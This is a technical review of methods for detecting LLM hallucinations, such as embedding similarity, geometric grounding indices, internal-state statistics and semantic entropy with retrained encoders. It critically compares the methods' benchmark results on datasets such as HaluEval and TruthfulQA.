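The averages alone are not enough to judge how poor a detector the encoder would be, because that also depends on the spread of the scores. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a gap of 0.08 between the averages would give an AUROC of about 0.87. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the AUROC would be about 0.71.

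The labels also measure recognition rather than accuracy. A response with one true fact and several false ones counts as recognised, while a vague response with no errors does not. The result is good evidence that invented text can score high, but weaker evidence about how well similarity reflects the number of errors.

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result for similarity in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. They tested 5,000 answers that LLaMA-2-7B gave to SQuAD v2 questions, each of which comes with a passage. Three versions of cosine similarity had AUROCs of about 0.41. Their best classifier, which used LLaMA's internal activations instead of its text, reached 0.858.

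The method's AUROC of 0.41 is slightly worse than chance (0.5). The test set-up may explain this. The method appears to compare each answer with the dataset's reference answers, but some SQuAD v2 questions have none because the passage does not contain the answer. A response that correctly says so could get a low similarity score because it has no reference to match. Word overlap did about as badly, at 0.42, which also suggests that the problem is the set-up rather than a weakness specific to embeddings.

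The comparison also favours the classifier. Another LLM, Mistral-7B, labelled the answers, and the classifier, unlike cosine similarity, had been trained on thousands of Mistral's labels. It could have learned some of Mistral's mistakes along with the real differences between good and bad answers.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, had a much more favourable result. It used a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to compare LLMs' answers with reference answers. The average similarity was 0.695 for answers that an LLM judge marked as correct and 0.284 for those it marked as incorrect. The gap was smaller when the LLMs had to reconstruct the original question, with averages of 0.571 and 0.431.

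The gap of 0.41 for medical answers is about five times the gap in the NameRank data, although different encoders produce different ranges of scores. The kinds of error probably differ too. A wrong diagnosis usually has a different name from the right one, and in a short answer that name may make up most of the text. Correct answers contained 71% of the reference's words on average, and incorrect ones 21%, so counting shared words might have separated them about as well.

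## Benchmark tests of detectors that use angles and directions

*Semantic Grounding Index* (Marín, 2025) proposes to detect answers that don't use their source by comparing the answer's distance from the source with its distance from the question. Suppose a user asks about a shop's refund policy, and the LLM makes general remarks about refunds without using the policy it retrieved. The answer is on topic, so it may lie fairly close to the policy, but it may lie even closer to the question.

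### The angle to the question and the angle to the source

The Semantic Grounding Index (SGI) divides one angle by another:

$$\text{SGI} = \frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle in radians between two vectors, $r$ is the answer, $q$ the question and $c$ the source. An index above 1 means the answer is closer to the source than to the question, which counts in this method as a sign that the LLM used the source.

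For example, an answer at 0.9 radians from the question and 0.6 from the source has an index of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A wrong answer whose vector has a cosine of 0.99 with that answer's is about 0.14 radians away from it. By the triangle inequality, the wrong answer's angles to the question and the source can each differ from the original's by at most 0.14. It is therefore at least 0.76 radians from the question and at most 0.74 from the source, so its index is above 1.02 and it still passes a cutoff of 1.

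Marín tested the index on 5,000 question-answering items from HaluEval with five encoders. The table also gives effect sizes, which are the difference between the average scores of correct answers and hallucinations, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Encoder | AUROC of the index | Effect size, index | Effect size, angle to question | Effect size, angle to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
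| MPNet | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 0.43 |
| MiniLM | 0.82 | 1.28 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| BGE | 0.82 | 1.27 | 1.48 | 0.41 |
| E5 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.39 | 0.45 |
| GTE | 0.81 | 1.13 | 1.44 | 0.40 |

Hallucinations were closer to the question than correct answers were. Marín calls this "semantic laziness" and suggests that an uncertain LLM stays near the question's wording, but the study did not measure uncertainty. For every encoder, the angle to the question alone separated the two groups better than the index did, so dividing by the angle to the source seems to have removed useful information.

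Marín also predicts from the triangle inequality that the index works best when the question and the source are far apart. The AUROC did rise, from 0.72 in the third of items with the smallest angle between question and source to 0.83 in the third with the largest. But the prediction doesn't strictly follow from the inequality. Marín argues that a small angle between question and source keeps the index near 1, but the inequality allows an index anywhere from 4 to 6 when that angle is 0.5 and the answer is 0.1 from the source.

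Hallucinations made up about 100% of the tenth of answers with the lowest index and about 65% of the tenth with the highest. These rates are hard to interpret because HaluEval has one false answer for every correct one. Either the sample contained far more hallucinations than correct answers, or the rates are wrong. If they are right, a high index is weak evidence that an answer is safe to accept.

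### The direction from question to answer

The index needs a source, which many chatbots do not have. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, therefore adds the Directional Grounding Index, written Γ. It uses the displacement from question to answer, which is the answer's unit vector minus the question's:

$$\hat\delta(q,r) = \frac{r-q}{\|r-q\|}, \qquad \Gamma = \hat\delta(q,r)\cdot\hat\mu$$

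A developer computes $\hat\delta$ for many verified question-answer pairs, then averages these vectors and rescales the result to length 1 to get the mean direction $\hat\mu$. The index is the cosine between a new answer's displacement and this mean direction, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

In two dimensions, suppose the question is at (1, 0) and the mean direction is (−0.6, 0.8). An answer at (0.6, 0.8) has a displacement of (−0.4, 0.8) and a directional index of 0.98. An answer at (0.6, −0.8) has the same cosine similarity with the question, but its displacement is (−0.4, −0.8) and its directional index is −0.45, so only the index distinguishes the two answers.

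Like the SGI, it has difficulty with small changes. In the earlier example, the wrong answer has a cosine of 0.99 with the original, which lies 0.9 radians from the question. Replacing the original with the wrong answer can change Γ by at most about 0.16, whatever the mean direction is.

A mean direction learned in one domain may also fail in others. In the January 2026 version of the taxonomy paper, learned directions reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.99 on LLM-written hallucinations within a domain, but only 0.50 across domains. The best directions for different domains were almost at right angles to each other. Marín's local version of the index addresses this by averaging only over the verified questions most similar to the new one.

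*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) gives stronger support for a shared direction. It used Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups relative to their spread. Genuine and hallucinated answers were hard to separate in the original embedding space but differed clearly along this direction, and answers from different LLMs fell on a common scale. A direction may therefore transfer more easily between LLMs than between subjects. Finding it requires labelled hallucinations, whereas Γ needs only verified answers.

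### Three types of hallucination

Marín uses these measures to divide hallucinations into three types:

- **Unfaithfulness:** the LLM ignores the source and stays close to the question. The SGI should detect this.
- **Confabulation:** the LLM invents something foreign to the subject, such as "FDIC stands for Federal Department of Inflation Control". The directional index should detect this.
- **Factual error:** the LLM gives a wrong detail in an otherwise suitable answer, such as a deposit insurance limit of $500,000 instead of $250,000. Neither index should detect this.

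The types are useful for describing what a detector might miss, but their definitions partly determine which types it can miss. Marín defines a confabulation as an answer outside the region of plausible answers and a factual error as one inside it. Nobody can observe this region directly, so if a detector misses an invented institution, one can always say that the answer was inside the region and was therefore a factual error.

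Tests on three datasets with human labels gave mixed results. On ExpertQA, where specialists judged 900 claims, Γ had an AUROC of about 0.70 and an NLI model had 0.45. On WikiBio, the NLI model did better by 0.13, and on the 81 items in FELM, the two were about equal. Marín attributes the WikiBio result to labels that mix confabulations with factual errors. That may be right, but the explanation came after the result. Labelling each error as one type or the other before running the detectors would test it better.

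*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) proposes a different set of three types of hallucination: drifting towards generic words, settling on the wrong subject, and entering a region that training did not cover. Korun examined the fixed vectors that 11 models assign to single tokens and found clusters of related words in every model. The study did not test any generated answers, so it is not evidence that these types occur or that a detector could find them.

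### False answers written by a person

LLMs wrote HaluEval's false answers on request, and Marín suspected that detectors might pick up traces of this process. A single non-expert therefore wrote false answers to 212 questions in nine domains, including medicine, law, finance and programming. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote plausible false answers to the same questions.

The test used plain cosine similarity. It counted a success when the question was closer to the correct answer than to the false one, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

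| Encoder | Human-written | Written by Claude | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 69% | 73% | 95% |
| MPNet | 78% | 76% | 97% |
| BGE-small | 72% | 73% | 97% |
| GTE-small | 69% | 74% | 88% |

Detection rates on HaluEval don't carry over to these questions. Marín concludes that a method reaching 95% on HaluEval is probably detecting traces of how LLMs write when asked for falsehoods. But Claude also wrote its false answers on request, and they were about as hard to detect as the human-written ones. So the high rates on HaluEval must have more to do with that dataset than with prompted falsehoods in general.

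The rates of 69% to 78% also overstate what a deployed checker could do. Like the triplet tests, this test compares two answers instead of using a fixed threshold. Suppose the correct and false answers score 0.80 and 0.75 for one question, and 0.60 and 0.55 for another. The detector passes the paired test on both questions, but no threshold accepts both correct answers and rejects both false ones. The average gap between paired answers was only 0.05 for MPNet and 0.01 for GTE-small, so scores could easily differ more between questions than between paired answers.

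The test picked out 56.9% of false answers in what Marín calls template domains and 87.8% in declarative domains. Answers in template domains follow a fixed form, such as a contract clause or a function signature, and a false answer changes only what fills a slot. In declarative domains, false answers often described a wrong mechanism and brought in words from another subject. This difference fits the results from minimal pairs, where a small edit to a shared sentence was often hard to detect. It is too large to be chance, but six of the nine domains had fewer than 15 questions each, so the rates for single domains are very uncertain.

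Because there was only one writer, some of the results may reflect that person's habits. The January version used 142 human-written false answers in three domains, and a single direction separated them from the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.96. Marín concluded at the time that human-written confabulations were easy to detect. However, Claude had written the correct answers and a person the false ones, so the direction may have detected who wrote each answer rather than whether it was correct.

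### False answers that score higher than true ones

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a harder test for any detector that relies on topic, because the true and false reference answers it supplies for each of its 817 questions can share a topic. For example, the misconception that the seasons come from the Earth's changing distance from the Sun is about the same topic as the true answer, the tilt of the Earth's axis.

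Marín tested several methods on pairs of true and false answers. An AUROC above 0.5 means true answers tended to get the better score.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.311 |
| Cosine similarity with the question | 0.365 |
| Γ, mean direction from other questions | 0.535 |
| Γ, mean direction from all true answers | 0.579 |
| Linear classifier on the raw vectors | 0.731 |

The two results for Γ differ because the higher one uses a mean direction calculated with the true answers under test included. The lower result is fairer and is indistinguishable from chance.

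Cosine similarity and the NLI model both tended to score false answers higher than true ones. Reversing the cosine scores would give an AUROC of 0.635, and reversing the NLI scores would give 0.689, so both contain information about truth, although Marín takes the result as support for the prediction that factual errors are undetectable. To use that information, a developer would need to know when to reverse the scores. The earlier paper found the angle to the question much less informative on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.478. Angles and cosines rank answers identically, so the difference must come from the encoder or the sample.

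The NLI result is weak evidence of how NLI models perform in their usual role, because TruthfulQA supplies no source in this test and a question contains few facts that could support or contradict an answer.

The classifier's 0.731 is the result that Marín, as mentioned earlier, attributes to writing style rather than truth. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, provide an independent check. They trained a linear classifier on six simple features of each answer, without the question:

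- the number of negation words;
- whether the answer opens with a negation;
- the rate of hedging words;
- the number of words;
- the average length of the words;
- the share of words that are distinct.

This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715 on 790 TruthfulQA pairs, almost as high as the embedding classifier, so surface features could account for nearly all of Marín's result. But the most useful feature was the number of negation words, not the length or hedging that Marín points to. Removing it lowered the AUROC to 0.641, while removing hedging or word count lowered it by less than 0.01.

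Negation is also partly tied to correctness in TruthfulQA, because the questions concern misconceptions and the right answer often denies something. A classifier that learned to treat denials as true would do well on TruthfulQA but could fail badly on ordinary questions, where a true answer is as likely to be "yes" as "no".

Two classifiers with similar scores may still use different information. Namjoo and colleagues cite an LLM-based classifier that chose the right answer 83% of the time without the question, and some of that success may come from factual knowledge. They also removed the most revealing pairs from TruthfulQA, leaving 476 on which their six features score only 0.528, close to chance. Running the embedding classifier on those pairs would test Marín's explanation more directly. If its score also fell to near chance, the case for style would be much stronger.

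### Why HaluEval gives such different results

On HaluEval, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.941 in Marín's taxonomy paper, while Sinha measured a false positive rate of 100% near 95% coverage. Both results could be correct, because a detector with a good AUROC can still fail at high coverage, as the NLI model did in Sinha's tests.

But the choice of threshold can't explain the whole conflict. Sinha's detector also did worse than chance at 67% and 80% coverage, and its false positive rates at those levels limit its AUROC to at most about 0.7.

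A more important difference is that Sinha compared the answer with the source, while Marín compared it with the question. Marín's 2025 paper also measured the angle to the source separately, using the same BGE encoder as Sinha. The effect size was only 0.41, which would give an AUROC of about 0.61 if the scores were normally distributed. So both found that comparison with the source separated the answers poorly. Marín's main tests used 5,000 items and Sinha's used 629, but sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between those results.

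Marín's 2025 and 2026 papers conflict. In the 2025 paper, HaluEval's false answers were closer to the question, but in the 2026 paper's table of paired tests, the correct answers were closer in 88% to 97% of pairs. Both papers use MPNet and MiniLM, so the choice of encoder can't explain the reversal.

The 2025 direction is easier to understand, because HaluEval's longer false answers can repeat more of the question's words. In the 2026 figures, the average cosine between the correct and false answers to a question was only 0.11 for MiniLM and 0.10 for MPNet, which one would expect from unrelated texts. So the test may have mistakenly paired correct answers with false answers to other questions. That would explain both the reversal and the high detection rates, since Sinha's detector also separated swapped answers perfectly.

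The 2026 paper has at least one other error. Its SGI results for MiniLM are identical to the 2025 paper's average over all five encoders, and it lists MiniLM's 2025 results under a different encoder's name.

An AUROC of 0.941, even if correct, would not be impressive on this benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues' six features, which include answer length, reached 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering part. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) found that picking the shorter answer was right 95.9% of the time. A classifier that only counted which words occurred in the answer had an AUROC of 0.966.

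The gap in length is also a problem for Marín's advice to use the SGI for long answers, where its AUROC rose to 0.89. The long answers in HaluEval are mostly false, so this figure is probably based on relatively few correct ones. Other benchmarks have inherited the flaw, including HaluBench, which Namjoo and colleagues report took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items directly from HaluEval.

### Detectors that use an LLM's internal states

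Sentence encoders work only with the finished text. A developer who runs an open-weight LLM can also use the vectors that the LLM computes for each token, and the LLM may have learned the relevant facts. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three statistics based on such internal states:

- The **hidden score** measures the volume that the token vectors span. For $m$ tokens whose vectors form the rows of a matrix $H$, it is $\frac{1}{m}\log\det(HH^{\top})$.
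- **Matrix entropy** measures how evenly the vectors spread over different directions.
- The **attention score** measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

The test was built from 550 correct question-answer pairs about multiplication, the years of historical events, and counting repeated words. The answers were then changed in controlled ways and given to Llama 3.1-8B to read. The table gives the AUROC for the strongest version of each change.

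| Change to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong product | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong year | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong count | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, all three domains together | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Several contradictory answers in a row | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

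The last four rows, which cover all three domains, show that a high score often has little relation to whether an answer is false. The hidden score and the attention score respond far more to an irrelevant answer than to a wrong number, and they rate contradictory answers as safer than correct ones. Matrix entropy rates contradictory answers as less safe than correct ones. The true accuracy is probably somewhat lower throughout, because Yeats and colleagues report the best of the LLM's 32 layers in each case.

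Performance falls to between 0.56 and 0.60 when the domains are combined because scores differ between domains. For instance, correct and wrong products might score 10 and 11, while correct and wrong counts score 20 and 21. A threshold that separates correct from wrong answers in one domain would then fail in the other. A general chatbot faces this problem constantly because its users can ask about anything.

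Yeats and colleagues largely solved this problem in their test by comparing each answer's score with the scores of altered versions. They made the altered versions by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer. They then subtracted the altered versions' average score from the original score and divided the result by the standard deviation of the altered versions' scores. If the original scores 5.0 and the altered versions average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the normalised score is −2, which suggests that the original number fits unusually well.

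With this correction, the hidden score and matrix entropy reached 0.96 across all three domains, even for the smallest errors, and the attention score reached 0.89. The method takes seven passes through the LLM instead of one. It also requires locating the claim to check and finding sensible alternatives to it, which is much easier for a number than for an explanation.

Their test of wording also accidentally tests negation. To simulate low confidence, they inserted "probably", "maybe" or, in the strongest version, "not". But if the product is 2438, "The answer is not 2438" is false, not uncertain. All three statistics detected the negated answers with an AUROC of 0.99 in multiplication, but 0.60 to 0.80 in history. Without a harmless inserted word for comparison, it is unclear how much of this comes from the meaning of "not".

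*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* tested a trained detector that combines how an LLM's vectors change from layer to layer with limited information about where they lie. It excluded HaluEval because of the gap in length. One test, FACTOR, offers a correct completion of a text and several wrong ones that each change a single fact. Although it was trained only on multiple-choice reasoning questions, the detector chose the correct completion 52%, 58% and 70% of the time on FACTOR's three parts with Llama 3.1-8B, compared with 25% for guessing.

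This is good evidence that internal states can reflect small factual edits, even in subjects outside the training data. But choosing the completion to which the LLM assigned the highest probability worked better on all three parts, scoring about 58%, 72% and 75%. On VitaminC, which requires checking a claim against a passage, the detector scored slightly higher, with 67% against 65%. Like Marín's paired test, these tests involve choosing between answers to the same item, so they don't show how well one threshold would work across many questions.

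## Tests of semantic entropy and other agreement measures

The detectors described so far mostly score a single answer. Agreement measures such as semantic entropy compare several answers that an LLM gives to the same question. They must treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, and "Paris" and "Madrid" as different ones.

### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in their 2024 paper. It has four steps:

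1. Sample several answers, usually ten or twenty, with enough randomness for them to vary.
2. Compare each answer with the existing groups. If an NLI model finds that the new answer and a group's answer entail each other, the new answer joins the group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
3. Give each group $k$ a share $p_k$. The simpler version uses the group's fraction of the answers. The other version adds up the probabilities that the LLM assigned to the group's answers and rescales them so that all shares sum to 1.
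4. Compute the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is 0 if all the answers are in one group. For ten equally weighted answers, it reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two agree. A detector flags questions with high entropy. To test the detector, researchers usually generate a separate answer with little randomness, label it right or wrong, and measure how well the entropy predicts the label.

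Entailment has to hold in both directions because a vague answer can follow from a precise one. "The capital is Paris" entails "The capital is in Europe", but the second does not entail the first.

Suppose an LLM names Paris five times and Madrid five times. Correct grouping gives two groups, each with a share of 0.5, so the entropy is −2 × 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.693. If the comparison fails to separate the two cities, all ten answers fall into one group and the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

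Splitting a group by mistake raises the entropy instead. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers to the question of which planet is third from the Sun. Three answers mean Earth, two mean Saturn and one means Mars, so the correct entropy is 1.01. An NLI model split them into five groups, which raised the entropy to 1.56. For instance, it separated "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" from "The answer is Saturn" because it found entailment in only one direction. Grouping by embeddings gave the correct three groups in this example.

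### Operators and aggregators

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, divide agreement methods into two parts. A comparison operator $s$ compares every pair of answers and fills a table $S$ with the results. An aggregator $F$ then turns the table into one uncertainty score:

$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x), \qquad U = F(S)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are two of the answers. In semantic entropy, the operator is the two-way entailment check and the aggregator is the entropy of the groups.

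Many variants replace the operator with an encoder. SINdex groups answers whose average cosine similarity is at least 0.95. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compares answers in five languages using LaBSE with a cutoff of 0.75, which native speakers helped choose.

SINdex also changes the aggregator, multiplying each group's share by the average cosine within the group. That average is at least 0.95, so the shares change by at most 5% and the result stays close to ordinary semantic entropy. Looser groups can lower the score, although Abdaljalil and colleagues say they always raise it. With five groups of equal size, lowering the average cosine from 1 to 0.96 lowers the score from 1.61 to 1.58.

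Other methods avoid yes-or-no grouping. Kernel language entropy links answers in a network, using the NLI model's entailment probabilities as link strengths, then simulates heat spreading through the network and computes an entropy from the result. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the heat simulation and entropy calculation but takes the link strengths from distances between embeddings. A spectral score uses the table of cosines directly.

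| Method | Comparison operator | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Two-way entailment, yes or no | Entropy of the groups |
| SINdex | Cosine with a cutoff of 0.95 | Slightly adjusted entropy of the groups |
| LaBSE version | Cosine with a cutoff of 0.75 | Entropy of the groups |
| Kernel language entropy | Entailment probability | Entropy of a network of answers |
| EGKE | Distance between embeddings | Entropy of a network of answers |
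| Spectral score | Cosine | Entropy of the table's eigenvalues |

### How a graded score can preserve the ranking

The spectral score is

$$U = -\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \ln \tilde\lambda_i, \qquad \tilde\lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{N}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of cosines and $N$ is the number of answers. The eigenvalues measure how the answers' vectors spread over different directions. If all ten vectors are the same, one eigenvalue equals 10, the others are 0 and the score is 0.

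Suppose five answers have one vector, five have another, and the cosine between the two vectors is $c$. The only nonzero $\tilde\lambda_i$ are $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$. If an encoder gives the Paris and Madrid answers a cosine of 0.91, these values are 0.955 and 0.045, and the score is about 0.18, much less than 0.693 but still above 0.

| Ten answers | Correct grouping | Grouping with a cosine cutoff of 0.75 | Spectral score |
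|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 Paris, 1 Madrid | 0.33 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5 Paris, 5 Madrid | 0.69 | 0 | 0.18 |

The cutoff treats the three cases the same, while the spectral score ranks them correctly. An encoder with a very narrow range of cosines can therefore still give a good AUROC. A cutoff of 0.95 would also separate the cities here, but only because it happens to be above 0.91.

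The example assumes that all answers naming the same city have the same wording. Suppose instead that all ten answers name Paris, five as "Paris" and five as "The capital of France is Paris". Hoche and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.362 between short reference answers and full sentences that gave the same fact. With that cosine, the spectral score is 0.63, more than three times the score for five Paris and five Madrid answers in matching sentences, so the detector would treat the consistent answers as less reliable.

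*Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) makes the same objection to scores that average the distances between answers. These averages count differences in wording as well as differences in meaning, so the paper recommends grouping equivalent answers first and measuring only the distances between groups. This solves the problem if the operator can group the answers correctly, but a plain encoder may put "Paris" and "Madrid" in the same group.

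*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different graded measure. The method embeds the answers, finds a few extreme points whose mixtures can approximate all the others, and measures the volume of the region between those points. The paper proves that the logarithm of this volume is an upper limit on the entropy of any distribution inside the region. But the volume depends mostly on the outermost points, not on how many answers lie near each one, so nine Paris answers and one Madrid answer can span the same region as five of each.

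This volume had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 13 of 20 combinations of five datasets and four LLMs. One of the datasets tests for ambiguous questions rather than false answers, and without it the volume did better in 10 of 16. The advantage was modest and varied by LLM. The volume did better on all five datasets with GPT-4o mini but on only two with Llama 3.1-8B.

### How the standard operators fail

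Hoche and colleagues tested the operators directly on pairs of answers to questions from Natural Questions. For the first test, they had an LLM change only the key fact in a correct answer, such as replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The table also includes the operator they trained later, which gave more suitable scores in every test.

| Pair of answers | Desired score | Standard operator | Its average score | Retrained encoder |
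|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different key fact | Low | Plain encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | Low | LLM's internal vectors | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest right answers | High | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and short reference answer | High | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full sentence and short reference answer | High | Plain encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |

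As with minimal pairs, the 0.91 means little without a comparison from the same encoder. The last row provides one, showing that the plain encoder scored contradictory sentences as much more similar than a sentence and a short answer giving the same fact.

The NLI model mostly failed in the opposite way. Hoche and colleagues attribute its score of 0.29 to the extra detail in the longer answer, which the shorter one doesn't entail. That can't fully explain the score, which averages both directions and would have been at least about 0.5 if the long answer had reliably entailed the short one. The model must often have missed entailment in this easier direction too. This may be partly because NLI models train mostly on complete sentences, while the short answer is often just a name.

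### Training an encoder for factual equivalence

Factual equivalence is the relation between two answers that give the same fact in reply to the same question. To teach it to an encoder, Hoche and colleagues used the variation in an LLM's own answers:

1. They sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1-8B to each of 3,160 questions.
2. Another LLM compared the answers with the reference and labelled them right or wrong.
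3. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one.
4. For each of these questions, they repeatedly drew a right answer as the anchor, a second right answer as the positive and a wrong one as the negative.

The encoder reads the question together with each answer. For one such triplet, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(a,n) - \cos(a,p) + 0.2\big)$$

where $a$, $p$ and $n$ are the vectors of the anchor, positive and negative. The loss is 0 once the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative is by at least 0.2. If the cosines are 0.91 with the wrong answer and 0.36 with the right one, the loss is 0.75.

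The negatives matter because they answer the same question, so the encoder can't reject them by topic. The table gives the average AUROC of the spectral score with different training.

| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (plain encoder) | 0.679 |
| Right answers only, no negatives | 0.650 |
| Negatives from other questions | 0.705 |
| Wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |

Training on matching pairs alone made the encoder worse. Random negatives helped, but the hard negatives tripled the gain. Other choices mattered less. Leaving out the question lowered the result from 0.759 to 0.742, and results with six different starting encoders were between 0.750 and 0.759.

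The retrained encoder also appears to give more weight to the relevant words. It averages token vectors, so tokens with longer vectors have more influence. In 232 correct responses to trivia questions, the longest token vector fell within the answer itself 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a randomly chosen token.

The training never treats two wrong answers as equivalent, since they may be wrong in different ways, so the encoder may not group repeated errors as reliably as repeated truths. Hoche and colleagues say it does, but their evidence is a single pair of sentences, "The capital of France is Madrid" and the same words reordered, which had a cosine similarity of 0.980. A larger test would be valuable because, if the encoder placed equivalent wrong answers farther apart than equivalent right ones, its uncertainty scores would predict errors better without measuring agreement any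 better.

### Results with the retrained encoder

The main test used six LLMs, three of which also read images, and six sets of questions. Each LLM answered three of the sets, giving 18 combinations, with 20 sampled answers per question. None of the LLMs or questions had been used in training.

| Method | Original operator | Original AUROC | AUROC with the retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, probability version | Entailment, yes or no | 0.610 | 0.726 |
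| Semantic entropy, counting version | Entailment, yes or no | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy, two versions | Entailment probability | 0.677 and 0.682 | 0.756 for both |
| Spectral score | LLM's internal vectors | 0.635 | 0.759 |
| Spectral score | Plain encoder | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The retrained encoder improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. Eighteen of these tested a method that isn't an agreement measure. It averages the LLM's uncertainty over the tokens of a single answer, and the retrained encoder gives more weight to the important tokens. That method accounted for three of the six failures, so the encoder improved the agreement measures in 105 of 108 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because the methods all used the same 18 sets of answers.

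The gains also varied by dataset. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the new operator raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.577 to 0.840. On ADVQA, a set of difficult questions about images, the AUROC rose only from 0.637 to 0.666.

The plain encoder outperformed NLI-based semantic entropy, 0.679 to 0.610, even though it gave contradictory sentences an average cosine of 0.91. A likely reason is that the spectral score keeps small differences between answers, as in the Paris and Madrid example, while semantic entropy reduces each comparison to yes or no. The plain encoder had no clear advantage over kernel language entropy, which used the same NLI model's graded probabilities.

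In Hoche and colleagues' results, both the operator and the aggregator matter, though the operator seems to matter somewhat more. With the NLI model as operator, moving from groups to a graded aggregator raised the AUROC by about 0.07. Replacing the NLI model with the retrained encoder raised it by 0.07 to 0.12, depending on the aggregator. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the operator, not the aggregator, limits these methods.

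Much of the remaining disadvantage of grouping came from the choice of cutoff. With the retrained encoder and the main test's cutoff of 0.5, the counting version of semantic entropy scored 0.724. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 reduced the score to 0.656, and raising it to 0.7 increased the score to 0.751, close to the scores of the graded methods. The cutoff stayed at 0.5 in the main test to avoid tuning it on the test results.

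An encoder also takes less compute, since it needs only 20 passes for 20 answers, while an NLI model can need 380. In tests, the comparison step took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question with the NLI model and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds with the retrained encoder. The plain encoder was equally fast, so the speedup comes from using an encoder, not from retraining it.

### Studies in which plain encoders did as well as NLI

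Other studies found that a plain encoder can replace the NLI model without retraining. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) embedded each answer together with its question and grouped the answers into compact, well-separated clusters. In tests of four LLMs on five datasets, their method had the best or tied-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 settings and beat NLI-based semantic entropy in 16.

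The differences were small, however. Averaged over all 20 settings, the AUROC was 0.791 for their method and 0.786 for semantic entropy, with a reported uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.04 for each figure. They tuned two clustering parameters separately for each LLM and dataset, choosing from up to 450 combinations by AUROC on labelled answers. This tuning could easily account for the gain of 0.005, since semantic entropy received none. A developer without labelled answers couldn't tune the method this way.

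Compared with semantic entropy, the method did worst on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, where it scored lower for three of the four LLMs. EGKE scored lower than semantic entropy on SVAMP for all six LLMs tested. Both results fit the evidence that encoders compare numbers poorly, though neither study checked whether that was the cause.

EGKE also nearly tied with semantic entropy overall. Sankalpana and colleagues report that EGKE had the highest average AUROC of all the methods they tested, 0.793 over 30 settings, but the average for semantic entropy in their tables is 0.792. The two studies share three authors, and most of the semantic entropy figures are identical for the LLMs that both tested, so the results should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

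EGKE does show how a plain encoder can work despite its high cosines. It converts the distance between two answers' vectors into a link strength:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|e_i - e_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly link strength falls with distance. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.91 have a squared distance of 0.18. With a bandwidth of 0.7, their link strength is 0.83, so Paris and Madrid would count as close. With a bandwidth of 0.1, it is about 0.0001. The 0.1 bandwidth, the narrowest that Sankalpana and colleagues tried, worked best for all six LLMs.

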